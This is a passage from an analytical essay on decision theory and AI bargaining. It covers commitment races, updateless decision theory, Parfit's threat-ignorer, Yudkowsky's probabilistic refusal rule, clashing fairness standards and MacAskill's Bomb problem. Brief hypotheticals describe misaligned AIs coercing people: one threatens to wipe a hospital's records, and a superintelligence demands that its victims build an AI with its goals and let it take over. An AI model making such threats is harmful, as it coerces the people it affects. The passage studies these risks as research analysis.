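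The payoffs support him. A blindfolded driver is like an agent that commits blind, so she goes straight only if she thinks the chance that the other car will go straight is below 1/12. In that case, a rival that can see the blindfold and knows what she believes will swerve, just as if she had thrown out her steering wheel. If she thinks the chance is higher, she swerves, and a rival that knows this goes straight and gets 4. The blindfold therefore helps only a driver who was already confident that the other would swerve, and if both drivers are confident and blindfolded, they crash.

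An AI may also find it hard not to look. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* started from the view that this would be easy, because real agents are products of long processes like evolution, and nobody has to simulate all of that. Its author later worried that an agent might imagine its rival by accident. This would be especially hard to avoid if the rival were a copy of a widely used AI model that the agent already knew well.

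### Acting later as if it had committed

An updateless agent seems not to need to avoid information or commit early. It can learn all about its rival and still follow the plan that would have been best before it learned anything. Yudkowsky has said that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, except perhaps where another agent punishes it for having learned something.

A reader of Kokotajlo's post made a similar case, describing UDT as the power to travel back in logical time. When the agent meets a blackmailer, it does what it would have committed to if it had considered such a case beforehand with the intelligence it has now. It therefore doesn't have to make hundreds of commitments early on, when it is less intelligent. The reader pictured the agent's life as a tree that branches wherever an observation or decision could have gone differently. Planning for the whole tree in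 advance would take too long, so the agent waits to see which branch it is on and works out only what the best overall plan would have it do there. The reader saw no drawback to this in theory, although even this much calculation would be too much in practice. The reader also granted that such an agent would be less transparent than one that had openly committed, and a rival that can't tell what the agent will do may make the threat anyway.

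Kokotajlo objected that nobody has defined this earlier self. The agent is supposed to imagine thinking about the blackmailer in advance with its current intelligence. But that intelligence comes partly from what it has learned, including that blackmailers like this one exist and how common they are. If the imagined self keeps this knowledge, it may plan to give in, and other agents will bully it, but if it loses too much, it will make commitments that look stupid in retrospect. Kokotajlo had heard of several ways to decide what to remove, and as far as he could recall, each failed in a different way.

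In Chicken, whether an agent should yield or resist can depend on one number it remembers, the share *p* of rivals that are unresponsive, meaning that they go straight whatever the agent's policy is. The other rivals are responsive and go straight only if they predict that the agent will yield. If the agent's policy is to yield, it gets 1 against every rival. If it resists, swerving only for rivals that swerve too, it gets 3 against responsive rivals and −10 against unresponsive ones, or 3 − 13*p* on average. Resisting is therefore better if *p* is below 2/13, about 15%.

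| What the imagined earlier self believes | Yielding | Resisting | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of rivals are unresponsive | 1 | 2.35 | Resist |
| 30% of rivals are unresponsive | 1 | −0.9 | Yield |
| This rival is unresponsive | 1 | −10 | Yield |

Suppose the agent's estimate was 5% when it was switched on, and it has since learned that the true figure is 30%. What it would have committed to depends on which figure it uses, and being intelligent isn't enough for the agent to know which is right to use. If the earlier self it imagines making the commitment is also allowed to know about this particular rival, the agent yields, as an updateful agent would.

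Kokotajlo had once resolved to be updateless. He later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to commit at the time, because he suspected that every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led to disastrous behaviour, though he had no clear example. The reader was less worried, because in most real situations either the parties meet repeatedly and can find an arrangement that suits everyone, or one of them is far more powerful. On that view, an AI should rely on rules learned from experience and accept some disadvantage in bargaining. This advice is reasonable for ordinary business but offers little help in a single encounter with very high stakes.

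### The opponent that always plays Hawk

Game theorists also call Chicken the Hawk-Dove game, where Hawk means going straight and Dove means swerving. In a later forum discussion of updatelessness, a commenter used HawkBot, a program that always plays Hawk, to show why the game is hard to reason about. The best reply to HawkBot is Dove. But if other agents predict that someone will play Dove against HawkBot, they will turn themselves into HawkBots, so playing Dove must be a mistake. Playing Hawk must be a mistake too, because an agent that plays Hawk against HawkBot is, in the commenter's words, "basically HawkBot" itself, and two HawkBots produce the worst outcome in the game.

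The last step leaves out agents that play Hawk only against HawkBots. Such an agent can still play Dove with everyone else, and two of them can both swerve if they recognise each other. But the agent does crash when it meets a HawkBot, and if that HawkBot was never going to respond to anyone's policy, the crash deters nothing.

Bullies can use the same reasoning as defenders. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, another forum discussion, concerns a prisoner's dilemma in which players can also threaten to use nuclear weapons. One participant imagines a player who defects, demands that everyone else cooperate, and attacks anyone who refuses. This player would attack even a rock, which always defects and can't be frightened. The attack gains nothing directly, but it shows other victims that they can't escape by turning themselves into rocks. The participant accepts the losses from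 attacking an occasional rock, and says the attacker has become a rock too. Someone who saw only the attack on the rock couldn't tell whether the attacker was a bully or was punishing bullies.

### No best way to play against everyone

Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Dai's post, argued that no decision theory could escape this. Even an ideal theory that settled how every game should go would surely swerve in Chicken against a rock with "straight" written on it. If two followers of the theory met, neither would have a claim to a better result than the other, so they would have to do equally well on average. With the payoffs used here, the best they could do is 3 each, by both swerving. But the rock gets 4 against a follower of the theory, while another follower would get at most 3.

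A driver following the theory could avoid this by crashing into rocks, but would then get −10 against a rock, while any driver who swerves gets 1. Whether the driver following the theory swerves or crashes, some other player does better against some opponent.

Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory. He was puzzled that the CDT agent in the prisoner's dilemma, which can reason, had good grounds for not becoming more like UDT. The distinction between a rock and a reasoning agent matters for deciding what rationality is, but it matters less for a designer, whose AI could easily meet a program that always goes straight.

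Kosoy is developing a theory of learning agents that haggle. Each agent first demands the best result it could hope for, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members are asking. Every agent ends up with at least as much as it could have secured alone, which in Chicken is the 1 it gets for swerving. Whether it gets more depends partly on how quickly it lowers its demands. Kosoy found that if the agents can also learn how quickly to lower their demands, they end up in something like Chicken again, where lowering them slowly is the equivalent of going straight.

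Kosoy also holds that no prior is best, because agents tend to do well in the kinds of world their priors treat as likely. An AI should yield if it expects to meet mostly rocks, but not if it expects mostly agents that read its code. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

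## Refusing unfair demands, and how refusal goes wrong

An AI that always makes the best of its situation gives others a reason to make that situation worse, so its designers might build it to refuse unfair demands instead. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) worked out how refusal could go when one of two people on a desert island uses a bomb to force the other to work for him.

### Parfit's coconut

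The man with the bomb is a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. His slave escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats whatever the consequences for her. He can see that she has changed, so he stops making threats.

Then the slave picks a coconut, and the man wants it. By bad luck, he forgets for a moment that she has changed and makes his usual threat. She knows he will carry it out, but she now believes it is rational to ignore threats, so she keeps the coconut and he blows up the island.

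Parfit still thinks it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, but not to keep the coconut, because she knew that keeping it would be disastrous for her and better for no one. He allows that she is not an irrational person, since she acted on a belief that it was rational for her to acquire. He calls this "rationally irrational".

A defender of updateless decision theory would disagree about the coconut, and say that refusing was part of the best policy, which the slave should follow even in the one case where it kills her. An AI's designers don't have to decide whether such a refusal is rational, but they face the same trade-off, because choosing a disposition to refuse means accepting refusals like this one. How good the trade-off is depends on how often somebody makes a threat that the disposition should have deterred, perhaps because they forgot about the disposition or never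 checked for it.

Parfit keeps that risk small by making everyone on the island transparent. He recognised that in the real world, where people can partly hide what they are like, it is hard to convince others that you ignore threats. If someone ignores a small threat and suffers only minor harm, others may suspect that she was just trying to build a reputation, and they learn little about what she would do if her life were at stake.

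Refusal also deters only some of the people who might make demands. Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. Announcing a harm is a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse only for the victim. A victim who is sure to refuse makes threats pointless, because carrying them out would also hurt the person who made them. But someone who gives a warning loses nothing by doing the harm when the victim refuses, and Parfit notes that the strong can exploit the weak in this way without making any threats. A misaligned AI that would lose nothing by wiping a hospital's records is giving a warning when it says it will wipe them, and a reputation for refusing demands may not protect the hospital.

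In an appendix, Parfit asks what happens if everyone can change their dispositions like this. A threat-ignorer gains only protection, so she never ends up better off than she was before anyone made threats. A threat-fulfiller can do much better, and does best when nobody else ignores threats. Each person therefore gains by becoming both, whatever the others do. But if everyone does it, nobody gains anything by making threats and everyone risks accidents like the one with the coconut, so they may all be worse off than if nobody had changed. Parfit mentions one exception, which is that nobody would gain by changing first if that would cause everyone else to change too. He thought this unlikely in a large society of people, but it may be more likely among AIs, since a developer can run many copies of one model.

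### Refusing some of the time

The slave lost everything because her refusal was total. Yudkowsky, replying to Kokotajlo, described a way of refusing that does less harm when it goes wrong. In an ultimatum game over $10, he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, and so has no reason to demand $6 instead of $5.

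The same reasoning gives a rule for any unfair demand. If the other player can fairly take at most *f* but demands a larger amount *d*, the rule is to accept with a probability just below *f*/*d*. The other player gets *d* if the demand is accepted and nothing if it is refused, so on average they get just below *f*, however large *d* is. The table shows the results for *f* = $5, with the probability set to exactly *f*/*d* for simplicity.

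| Demand | Chance of accepting | Demander's average | Refuser's average | Refuser's payoff from always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

Once a demand has been made, refusing it some of the time always costs the refuser money. The average cost is 67 cents for a $6 demand, 86 cents for a $7 demand and 44 cents for a $9 demand. The demander loses more. For example, a player who demands $9 gets an average of $4 less than they would from someone who always accepts.

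Yudkowsky says that nobody can get around this policy by committing before he does, because his answer depends only on what they demand. He also doesn't retaliate. At worst, the deal falls through, and he says he is not "locked into warfare" with anyone who wants $6. The AIs in Kokotajlo's story, by contrast, resolve to punish bullies heavily.

The rule works only for an agent that keeps to its policy, as the slave did with her coconut. When chance decides against a $6 demand, the agent has to turn down $4 and take nothing, but an updateful agent would change its mind at that point and take the $4. The other player must also be unable to foresee how chance will decide. A rival who can read an AI's program and knows which random numbers it will use can demand $9 exactly when the AI is going to accept.

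A stricter player could refuse every demand above $5. That would deter greedy rivals more strongly, but it would also prevent deals with honest ones. If the other player sincerely believes that $5.50 is their fair share, the strict player always gets nothing, while a player following Yudkowsky's rule still reaches a deal about 91% of the time.

Because of this leniency, the rule deters greed only slightly. Suppose an AI accepts $9 demands 54% of the time. A rival that demands $9 from it expects $4.86, just 14 cents less than it would get by asking for $5. If the rival can't tell this AI from others that always accept, it gains by demanding $9 from everyone once more than about 3% of them always accept. That threshold rises to 26% if the AI accepts only 40% of the time, and to 56% if it never accepts. The lenient version of the rule therefore works best when nearly everyone uses it, or when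 rivals can see who does.

### Punishing someone's idea of fairness

A rival can also use the rule against the AI. Suppose the rival will demand $9 whatever happens. An AI that thinks $5 is the most the rival can fairly take gets 56 cents on average, while an AI that thinks $9 is fair gets $1. The first AI loses money because it sometimes refuses a demand it considers unfair, and the rival loses money from those refusals too.

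Martín Soto, a researcher who has written about updatelessness, put a sharper version of this objection to Yudkowsky. The rival could punish the AI more the further the AI's standard of fairness is from the rival's own. To do as well as it can against this rival, the AI should adopt the rival's standard. The AI has a reason to keep its own standard if it expects the rival to adapt, as Yudkowsky's rule assumes, but a reason to change it if it expects the rival to hold firm. Soto thought the two arguments reached opposite conclusions for exactly the same reason, and that it was unclear which was stronger.

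Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would play this way. In the game Soto seemed to have in mind, he said, each player picks a level of sophistication and the player with the higher level gets $9. He expects any agent above some minimum intelligence to behave so that its opponents gain nothing from trying to be a level above it. He said that if he met someone foolish enough to play the game of levels, he would hold out for $9 himself, whatever level they picked.

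Soto agreed that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, and that many might, but he wanted a reason to think it likely. He thought the principle that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself an idea of fairness, only more abstract, and that agents could disagree about it just as they disagree about how to divide dollars. A young superintelligence might believe that most others were simulating it and would adapt to whatever they found, and so want to be stubborn. Soto added that the refuser also loses money when a deal falls through.

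Yudkowsky's answer shows how a sensible agent would like the game to go, but it doesn't establish that the agent's opponents will see things the same way. This is also Anthony DiGiovanni's main complaint in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for the proposal that agents commit to fair demands and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that it would solve the bargaining problem only if nearly all capable agents adopted it or an agent's rivals chose their own policies in response to it.

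He finds the second condition hard to count on. An agent that adopts the Fair Policy deliberately doesn't choose its policy in response to its rival's, because doing so would make it exploitable. The rival may have reasoned the same way and fixed a high demand without finding out what the agent would do, which makes it an unresponsive opponent. Such a rival need not be stupid, since its demand may have been a good bet given what it believed at the time.

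Capable agents would probably have to reason about bargaining in much the same way for nearly all of them to adopt the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni doubts they will. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still describe a situation differently or notice different facts about each other. He accepts that capable agents tend to converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem, but in bargaining the best method depends on whom an agent is dealing with. An AI will have learned that high demands work if it has always dealt with pushovers, but not if it has always dealt with stubborn agents. An AI may also face a high-stakes negotiation long before it reaches its peak ability.

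In the discussion of his 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto questioned whether enough intelligence would settle the matter. As an AI gets better at the board game Go, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks reaching efficient agreements is more like playing against a copy. Smarter agents find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves, and it takes a further argument to show that the first effect outweighs the second.

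DiGiovanni doesn't expect high demands to be normal, because they are riskier than fair ones, which a wider range of agents will accept. But he argues that "probably fine" is a weak guarantee when a single failure could be a catastrophe. In the comments on his post, he says that training an AI to follow the Fair Policy "with no other robustness measures" is probably a bad decision.

### From one game to a decision theory

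Wei Dai questioned the rule itself. He had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to extend that reasoning to other games or build it into a decision theory, even one described as loosely as his own early versions of UDT. Another reader similarly asked whether timeless decision theory would produce the rule when applied to the ultimatum game.

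The rule needs a figure for what is fair, which is easy to find in this game because the players differ only in who makes the demand. Yudkowsky said he invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommended the same suspicion about commitment races. DiGiovanni thinks the two problems differ. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and only need a way to get there. In a bargaining problem, both players prefer many outcomes to a fight but disagree about which one to choose. Greater ability helps with the first kind of problem, which comes from nature, but the second kind comes from the other player, whose abilities may be growing as well.

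Dai suggested that the solution might be much less tidy than Yudkowsky hoped, with everyone trying to win the races by being as clever as possible, or with some mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties a solution would need, and could not derive the solution from first principles.

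### Two honest refusers

Refusing unfair demands can lead to conflict even when nobody is greedy. The two AIs that go to war in *The Commitment Races problem* both want to stop bullies and differ only over whether to judge a demand by the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. On the supercomputer, where AI A could use all 100 hours and AI B only 50, the Nash solution favours B and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution favours A. To see what happens when both AIs refuse unfair demands, we can score each out of 10 for how much of its possible use it gets, so that A earns a point for every 10 hours and B a point for every 5. With A's score written first, the possible results fill a shape with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (5, 10) and (10, 0). If the AIs fail to agree, they get (0, 0).

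Once A has more than 5 points, each further point for A lowers B's maximum score by two. If A's score is *a*, B can get at most 20 − 2*a*. The product of the scores, *a*(20 − 2*a*), is largest at *a* = 5, so the Nash solution is (5, 10). Each AI can get at most 10 points, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes their scores equal. Solving *a* = 20 − 2*a* gives about (6.67, 6.67).

Each AI can defend the standard that favours it. Suppose A, like B, could at first use only 50 hours, so both solutions gave each AI 50. Then A gets a larger job and could use all 100. The Nash solution still gives each AI 50 hours, and B can argue that A's larger job is no reason for B to lose hours it was already using. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises A's share to about 67 hours, which A can defend on the grounds that an equal split would give B everything it could use but A only half of what it could use.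 Neither argument is a pretext for bullying, and mathematicians have proposed principles that support each of them.

Now suppose both AIs follow Yudkowsky's rule. If A proposes (6.67, 6.67), B thinks A's fair share is only 5, so it accepts with a probability just below 5/6.67, or 75%. Each AI then averages about 5 points. If B proposes (5, 10), A thinks B's fair share is only 6.67, so it accepts with a probability just below 67%. A then averages about 3.33 points and B about 6.67. The chance that the computer does no work for either AI is about a quarter if A makes the offer and about a third if B does.

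The AI that makes the offer could have adopted the other's standard without losing any points, and the other's score would have doubled. If A had proposed (5, 10), for instance, A would still have had 5 points, and B would have had 10 instead of 5. But A would have seen that as giving in to a bully. If the AIs had resolved to punish bullies, as Kokotajlo's do, instead of just refusing them, both would have ended up with negative scores.

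It is not easy to avoid this by being more tolerant. If B accepts any split that either standard allows, A can propose (6.67, 6.67) every time and be sure of getting it, so B has in effect adopted A's standard. If A is equally tolerant, they still have to pick one of the two splits, and whichever AI becomes slightly less tolerant will get its way.

A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested a more limited tolerance, in which the AI makes an exception for a reasonable standard that it had not thought of when it committed. Kokotajlo liked the general idea but warned that working out the right exceptions could take a very long time. Meanwhile, the AI might discover that some agent was going to threaten it no matter what it did, and a cowardly AI would then make an exception for that agent too.

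The same reader knew of real groups of people who ended up punishing one another because they were trying to coordinate on slightly different principles. Some had been trying to apply ideas from this field. People can usually talk and make up afterwards, but AIs that have bound themselves may not be able to.

### A detector for exploitation

Kokotajlo agreed with Dai that there might be no simple algorithm that handles all of this well. He thought many ordinary people might do better in a realistic world of varied agents than the best algorithm in the CDT, EDT and UDT family, so he suggested looking outside it. One could start from a person known for wisdom and good character, imagine them without their faults, and give them time, a secure place to work and every tool they wanted, including decision theories to consult.

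Kokotajlo's other suggestion is to give the AI a classifier that scores each option on whether choosing it would mean being exploited. The AI compares the expected results of its options as usual, but won't choose any option that scores too high. Alternatively, the AI could count being exploited as an enormous loss when it adds up the expected results. Kokotajlo suspected that these two designs might be equivalent but wasn't sure. They could differ when exploitation is possible but not certain. An AI that counts exploitation as an enormous loss might make great sacrifices to reduce a tiny risk of it, while an AI with a simple ban would ignore any risk too small to trigger the classifier.

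How well either design works depends on the detector. A clever opponent might search for an exploitative demand that the detector misses, much as people find images that fool image classifiers. The detector might also mistake good deals for exploitation and make the AI turn them down. Kokotajlo thought the first problem might not be very hard. An opponent that is far more intelligent, or that can run a detailed simulation of the AI, will probably win anyway. The AI can also treat the use of a simulation to find gaps in its detector as exploitation, so it would be vulnerable only if it did not know about the simulation. He also imagined a detector that the AI could revise through moral reasoning. The detector would check that reasoning too, so that nobody could persuade the AI to drop its defences.

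This seems too optimistic about an AI overseeing a smarter one, which is the case where designers would most want the defence to hold. The detector also doesn't settle what is fair. A detector built around the Nash solution would go off when A proposed (6.67, 6.67), and one built around the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would go off when B proposed (5, 10), so the two AIs would collide just as before.

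DiGiovanni objected that a ban on being exploited protects an AI only from opponents that adapt to it. Others may have adopted their own ban on settling for less than they demand. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation means the exploiter benefits, so nobody can exploit a rock or an agent that never gives in to threats, though they can still do terrible things to it. DiGiovanni accepted this but called it "kind of trivially true", since the hard part is to resist exploitation without suffering too much. They agreed that some opponents might already have committed to being nasty to anyone who doesn't surrender, and that refusing could then do more harm than good, depending on how common such opponents are. DiGiovanni thought probably only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would want such a commitment, but added that nobody knows what misaligned AIs might prefer. He prefers to leave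 the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs and to make sure beforehand that safe Pareto improvements, or something like them, limit the damage.

Kokotajlo was still moderately optimistic. If most agents have defences, as he expects, a bully will waste its resources and get into fights, and the others may join forces against it before it starts bullying. People have faced similar problems. In some cultures, anyone could swear a binding oath and would lose a great deal of status by breaking it. There is also historical evidence about which ideas of fairness have worked between people from different cultures. An AI could learn from this. It could also avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain.

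The evidence from history is less reassuring than it sounds, because none of those people could read one another's minds or rewrite their own. Dai doubted that AIs would handle threats better than people do if they learned from people or deferred to them. He noted that many people give in to empty threats, and that film heroes regularly give in to villains. He also thought that losing could become much worse. Someone who exploits people today has to keep them alive to work and avoid making them so miserable that they rebel. A superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

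Kokotajlo granted that AIs which defer to people will handle threats about as well as those people do. When he imagined AI development leading to a really nasty conflict, he assigned much of the probability, possibly most of it, to cases in which AIs defer to people. He assigned another large share, possibly a larger one, to cases in which people knowingly or unknowingly build AIs that simply choose whatever has the best consequences.

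## The Bomb problem and what each decision theory says to do

Parfit's threat-ignorer died over a coconut because the policy that usually protected her was fatal in that case. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill described a starker case called Bomb. It involves no threats and nobody left to deter, so an agent that sticks to the policy it was best to adopt in advance dies without gaining anything.

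### Two open boxes

The agent in Bomb must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left has a live bomb in it. If the agent takes Left, the bomb will go off and the agent will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box it would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She made only one mistake per trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left the agent a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left.

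The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. It will never meet anyone again or face another choice that somebody has predicted, so it would gain nothing from building a reputation by taking Left.

A CDT agent takes Right because the bomb is already in Left and the agent's choice can't remove it. An EDT agent also takes Right, because it can see the bomb, so its choice is no longer evidence about what the predictor did. An FDT agent takes Left. It imagines its decision function outputting "Left" in this situation. The predictor's simulation ran the same function, so it would also have chosen Left, the predictor would have left that box empty, and the agent would have kept its $100.

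The FDT agent can reason like this while looking at the bomb because, unlike a CDT agent, it doesn't update its beliefs about the world when it sees the bomb. It uses what it sees only to determine which output of its function to imagine setting.

### The sum

Let *e* be the predictor's error rate and *D* the dollar value the agent puts on avoiding death. Suppose for now that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. If the agent's policy is to take Left even then, it will find a bomb only when the predictor errs, so it loses *e* × *D* on average. If its policy is to take Right, it will almost always find a bomb and pay the $100. Left is therefore the better policy if *D* is less than $100/*e*.

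With MacAskill's error rate, that limit is $10²⁶. If a trillion trillion agents followed each policy, on average one Left-taker would die. The Right-takers would all live, but together they would pay $10²⁶, nearly a trillion years of the world's present economic output.

*D* is a rate for trading small risks of death against money, and using it doesn't require anyone to be willing to die for that sum. People who drive across town to save $100 accept a much greater chance of death than one in a trillion trillion. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. With *D* at $10 million, the answer depends on the error rate as follows.

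| Predictor's error rate | Average loss from Left | Average loss from Right | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 | Right |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | Equal |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $100 | Left |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | Far below a cent | $100 | Left |

Even an updateless agent takes Right if the predictor errs once in 1,000 times. An agent that would not risk death for any amount of money takes Right however rarely the predictor errs.

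One reader of MacAskill's post remarked that someone who sees the bomb is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to be the victim of such a rare mistake. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everyone. If its policy is to take Left and it sees a bomb, it should be almost certain that she is a fraud. But an updateless agent still uses its initial estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million costs it $10 on average, which is less than the $100 it would pay to take Right. It therefore takes Left, even though it is now almost sure that its policy had no influence on the bomb.

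### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent also sees a bomb in Left, and Wei Dai pointed out in a reply that this matters a great deal. The agent's policy has to cover two observations, a bomb in Left or an empty Left, and the predictor learns only how the agent responds to the one she shows the simulation. The table gives the average losses.

| If Left has a bomb | If Left is empty | Loss if the simulation sees an empty Left | Loss if the simulation sees a bomb |
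|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | *e* × *D* | *e* × *D* |
| Take Right | Take Left | *e* × $100 | (1 − *e*) × $100 |
| Take Right | Take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Take Left | Take Right | (1 − *e*) × *D* + *e* × $100 | *e* × *D* + (1 − *e*) × $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, the policy in the second row is best for anyone who values their life at more than $100. The simulated agent takes the empty Left box, so the predictor plants no bomb, and the real agent nearly always takes Left for free. If the real agent does see a bomb, the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, and the agent can pay $100 to live. On this reading, an updateless agent therefore agrees with CDT and EDT, and the case is not an objection to being updateless.

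The theories disagree only if the simulation sees a bomb. Then the predictor's decision depends on how the agent responds to seeing one, and the first row is best as long as *D* is below the limit. An agent that sees a bomb also can no longer be sure that it is the real agent rather than the simulation. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that it is almost certainly the simulation. If the agent's policy is to take Left, its simulated self always sees a bomb, while its real self sees one only once in a trillion trillion times. Choosing Left in the simulation then saves the real agent $100 and hurts nobody.

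Armstrong gave a different answer for a predictor who makes her forecast without simulating anyone. He thought an agent that knows she predicted Right should take Right, because its situation is like waking up halfway through Parfit's hitchhiker, after the driver has already decided to help. Other defenders of FDT would still take Left, since an accurate forecast depends on the agent's decision function no matter how the predictor makes it.

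### Agents that care only about themselves

Dai thought that one version of MacAskill's argument does work, at least against using UDT as a guide for people. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb and the agent cares only about itself, whether it is the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, its choice doesn't matter to it, because the simulation ends as soon as it chooses. If it is the real agent, Left will kill it. So it has a reason to take Right and none to take Left.

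A UDT agent can't reason this way. Its values apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark anyone as "me", so inside the simulation it cares about the real agent as much as about itself. Dai thinks people plausibly do have selfish values of this kind, and that a decision theory for people should perhaps be able to handle them. But he sees no sense in giving an AI such values, so he doesn't count this version of Bomb against UDT as an account of how AIs should ideally decide.

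A reader answered that even a selfish person would want, before opening their eyes, to bind themselves to take Left. Dai agreed, but said that a person who had not done so could still call taking Right rational, and he was not sure how to reply to them. The reader suggested the person could adopt UDT from then on, with values that count only the copies who saw the bomb without having bound themselves. Dai thought this would replace the person's selfishness with a different and perhaps alien kind, and that they might want to think for a long time before agreeing.

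The same reader noted that an AI that pursues its own reward is more like a selfish agent than one with goals for the world as a whole. Dai's point is about which values designers should aim for. If training instead produces an AI that cares only about its own reward, that AI has the same reason to take Right as a selfish person.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's main complaint is that taking Left breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each option would bring should choose the option with the highest payoff. Agents need expected values only when they are unsure, and the agent in Bomb knows exactly what will happen. MacAskill says a very similar principle could cover agents who are almost certain, in response to the objection that a good reasoner is never completely certain.

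Armstrong and several others replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the traveller is already safe in the city and knows it, so paying only loses her $1,000. Anyone who thinks she should pay must therefore reject the principle. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000 and make the driver 99% accurate. If that accuracy holds for both honest and dishonest travellers, a policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing costs 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

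That weakens the principle but doesn't prove that the agent in Bomb should take Left. The traveller is alive because of her policy and pays in the situation it was meant to bring about, whereas the agent in Bomb burns to death in the situation its policy was meant to prevent. A person could therefore reasonably pay the driver and still refuse to take Left.

In his reply, Abram Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet looks irrational now. Demski argues that because Bomb states those odds, it is a mistake to judge the policy by the one case where it fails. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's work on FDT, compares such a judgment to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later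 crashed.

The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost and a passenger on a falling plane have nothing left to choose, while the agent in Bomb can still walk away for $100. Vaniver gave a closer example. A predictor offers to bet $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin, and either side can back out after the toss. If the predictor loses, it pays only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. According to Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that loses the toss should keep its dollar. But an agent that would do this never collects when it wins, so its expected gain is zero, compared with 50 cents for an agent that pays.

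Demski also asks critics to describe how agents get into the situation, which he calls the problem's "construction". He judges agents by how well they do across all the situations it might lead to. If the construction is MacAskill's predictor, Left is the better policy. If an experimenter just puts a bomb in Left and forges the note, the bomb doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and an updateless agent that knew the procedure in advance would take Right. Demski cites MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which a correspondent argues that such problems need more detail, and that with it game theorists would probably get the right answer by their usual methods.

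MacAskill objected to judging choices by the prior. Suppose someone used to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both and found they prefer hummus. Their prior favours avocado, but they should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that the best policy according to the prior is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like, so an updateless agent chooses hummus too. Such an agent ignores what it has learned only in problems where someone else's behaviour depends on how it would respond to that information.

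Another reader thought Bomb was persuasive mainly because people handle tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, and that choice involves no predictor. The reader proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, while a policy of taking Right costs almost $100. An agent that sees the fine in Left and takes Left anyway is still certain to pay $900 more than it would for Right, but this seems much less mad than choosing to burn to death.

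Some defenders of FDT question whether the agent should assume that the situation it sees is real. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) argues that agents who take Left virtually never see the bomb. One commenter went further, saying that most people assume the described situation is real, whereas in UDT its reality depends on the agent's policy. A predictor can work out how an agent would respond to a bomb even if no bomb ever exists, and the agent inside that calculation "sees" one. Another commenter found this incoherent, since anything that is happening to you must be real. This objection is hard to answer for the rare agent who does face the bomb, because MacAskill's description explicitly allows for that agent.

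### Schwarz's reply

Schwarz calls FDT's advice "insane" in a milder case. A blackmailer threatens to reveal something a person has done, which would ruin them, unless they pay $1, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this person *is* being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

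MacAskill also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents who face the bomb, CDT agents lose $100 and FDT agents die. Among all agents the predictor examines, FDT agents do better on average. Both comparisons are correct, and the disagreement is over which one measures rationality. MacAskill allows that a good disposition can produce a bad act, so he could accept the second comparison as a test of dispositions and still say that the agent should take Right.

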